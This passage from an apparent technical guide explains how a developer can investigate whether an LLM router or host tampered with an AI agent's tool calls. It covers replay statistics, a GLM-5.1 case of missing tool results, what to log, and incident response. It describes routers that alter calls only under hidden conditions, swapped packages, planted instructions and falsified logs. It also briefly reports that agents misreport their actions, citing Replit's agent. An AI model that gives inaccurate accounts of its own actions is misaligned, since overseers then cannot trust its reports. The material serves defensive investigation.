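| Through the router and at the host, but not at the reference endpoint | A serving fault, model substitution or a hostile host | Which of these it is, and whether legitimate settings explain it |
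| Only through the router | A change by the router, or a different host or model behind it | Whether the change was deliberate, and who made it |
| Nowhere | Chance, or a rare or conditional change | Almost every cause |

Suppose the package appears in 12 of 100 replays through the router and in none of 100 sent directly to the host. If both routes were equally likely to produce it, all 12 would come through the router about once in 6,000 times. This is strong evidence that the router makes a difference, but it doesn't prove dishonesty, since a prompt that the router adds for all its customers could have the same effect.

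A call that doesn't recur is harder to interpret. According to Wang, Alam and colleagues, zero recurrences in 15 runs are still compatible with a true rate of about 20%, and zero in 30 with about 11%. By the same formula, zero in 100 is compatible with a rate of 3.7%.

These limits assume that every replay has the same chance of triggering the change. Crosley reports that one router in the survey by Liu and colleagues altered calls only after the first 50 requests. Another did so only in sessions that ran without approval and involved certain programming languages. A few replays from a new account would have missed both. The developer should therefore use the original account and keep the session as similar as possible, but the router could still be the source even if no replay shows the change.

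### An agent whose tool results disappeared

Skipping the replay can lead an investigator to blame the wrong party. *When Tool Calls Succeed But Nothing Happens* (Bob, 2026) describes autonomous gptme sessions in which GLM-5.1 did far worse than other models. OpenRouter passed the requests to Z.ai, the model's developer. In 9 of 13 sessions, the model accomplished nothing. It made about 20 sensible, well-formed tool calls per session, but every result came back empty, with no error message. Eventually the model wrote that the tools were running but their output wasn't reaching it.

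Bob concluded that the route through OpenRouter was dropping the results, and stopped using the model. Bob compared it with GLM-5-Turbo, which accomplished nothing in only 9% of its sessions on the same route. But this comparison changes the model, not the route, so it can't show that the route was at fault. Bob doesn't report sending the same requests directly to Z.ai.

Other users had the same problem without OpenRouter. In *Bug*, an April 2026 thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, users reported missing tool results when using GLM models at the host Modal and at Z.ai's own endpoint. One user found that Roo Code worked with the same model, key and address at Modal, while Cursor's built-in agent failed. Ozan (2026) reported in *Custom Model cannot see the outputs* that the tool output was visible to the user in Cursor but not to the model, and that OpenCode and Claude Code didn't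 have this problem. Cursor's support staff replied that results don't always get back to the model in the format the provider expects.

The chat template may explain why the choice of agent mattered. According to a proposed fix on Hugging Face, GLM-5.1's template handles a tool result differently if the agent sends it as a structured list instead of plain text. Two agents could therefore send the same tool result but give the model different prompts. In a separate Hugging Face thread, a user reported that GLM-5.1 missed tool results in about half of runs with identical inputs, and a reply announced an updated template.

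A formatting fault is therefore more likely than a router that drops data, though Bob used a different agent and may have had a different problem. Inspecting the request that gptme sent would have narrowed down the cause. Agents run their own tools, so if the tool results were already missing from that request, OpenRouter couldn't have removed them. If the results were present, sending the same request directly to Z.ai would have tested whether OpenRouter was responsible.

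Missing results can also cause unexpected tool calls. The user in the Hugging Face thread saw GLM-5.1 try one command after another to get information it had already received. In the build example, a model that can't see that lodash installed might try other packages, and those calls could look like tampering in a log.

### What to log beforehand

Most of this evidence is available only if the agent was already saving it.

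| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Raw response, with headers and time | Whether the agent's own parser changed the call |
| Full request, including messages, tool definitions and settings | Whether the request allowed the call, and what to replay |
| Tool results, and files and pages the agent read | Whether they contained planted instructions or came back empty |
| Model name requested and model name returned | Whether the endpoint admits to using another model |
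| Host chosen by the router | Where to send the direct replays |
| Request identifiers | Which entries in the router's and host's records match the call |
| Versions of the agent and any serving software the developer runs | Whether the problem began with an update |
| Commands that ran and files that changed | What the agent actually did |

The last record should come from the operating system or the sandbox rather than from the model's account of what it did. Wang, Alam and colleagues judged harm from the final state of the test environment because agents misreport their actions, as Replit's agent did.

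A developer who runs the model should also be able to recover the exact tokens it received. The engineer who debugged Kimi K2 on vLLM says these tokens are the only certain evidence of the subtlest prompt faults, because two prompts that look alike as text can differ as tokens.

Crosley advises removing secrets from the log and storing it where the router can't reach it. Keeping the name of each removed credential helps the developer identify which ones to replace later. The log that Liu and colleagues tested took about 1.26 kilobytes per entry, though full copies of long conversations would need far more space.

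### The router's own records

Wang and Tian point out that a gateway's operator both chooses the route and writes the logs used to explain and bill for it. An operator who replaced lodash with another package could record the replacement as the host's original answer. A router log that matches the agent's copy is therefore weak evidence that the router didn't change the call. An intruder who controls the gateway could also edit its logs.

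A log that contradicts the agent's copy is more useful. If the router recorded lodash arriving from the host and the agent received something else, the change probably happened in the router or after it, since an operator would have little reason to invent such a record. An honest operator's logs can also help locate a serving fault, but they have gaps. OpenRouter looks for unparsed tool calls only in the first 1,024 characters of a reply, and only if the reply begins with the name of a requested tool, so it would not count a call that follows a sentence of explanation.

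The host's record is better evidence about the router if the host gives it directly to the developer. The developer may need the router's help to get it, because the router holds the account with the host and the developer may not have the host's request identifier. If the host is the suspect, its record has the same weakness as the router's. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that an outside investigator, who sees only inputs and outputs, can reach only low-confidence conclusions. The developer may be able to show that the router makes a difference, but checking a closed model's weights for a backdoor requires the provider's cooperation.

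### First steps after suspected tampering

The developer should stop sending the agent's work through the router without waiting for proof. If the package was installed, the developer should disconnect the machine from the network, because an installer can run code as soon as it finishes downloading, and check the machine for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. Removing the package isn't enough because, as Crosley notes, a swapped package can stay in the local cache and a later session may install it again. Rebuilding the machine from a clean copy is safer than trying to find everything the package changed.

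The router could have copied any credential in a prompt, a tool result or a file the agent read. The package could have taken others from the machine, even if the agent never opened them. The developer should use a different computer to replace all of these credentials and revoke the old ones, since creating a new key doesn't disable the old one. Each service's access records may show whether anyone else has used the old credentials.

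Even if the replays suggest that the strange call happened by chance, the keys need replacing because the router could have copied them. Earlier sessions through the same router also need review, including code changes that passed their tests.

If possible, the developer should finish the replays and get the host's records before contacting the router's operator. A dishonest operator who hears of the investigation can stop altering calls and edit the logs.
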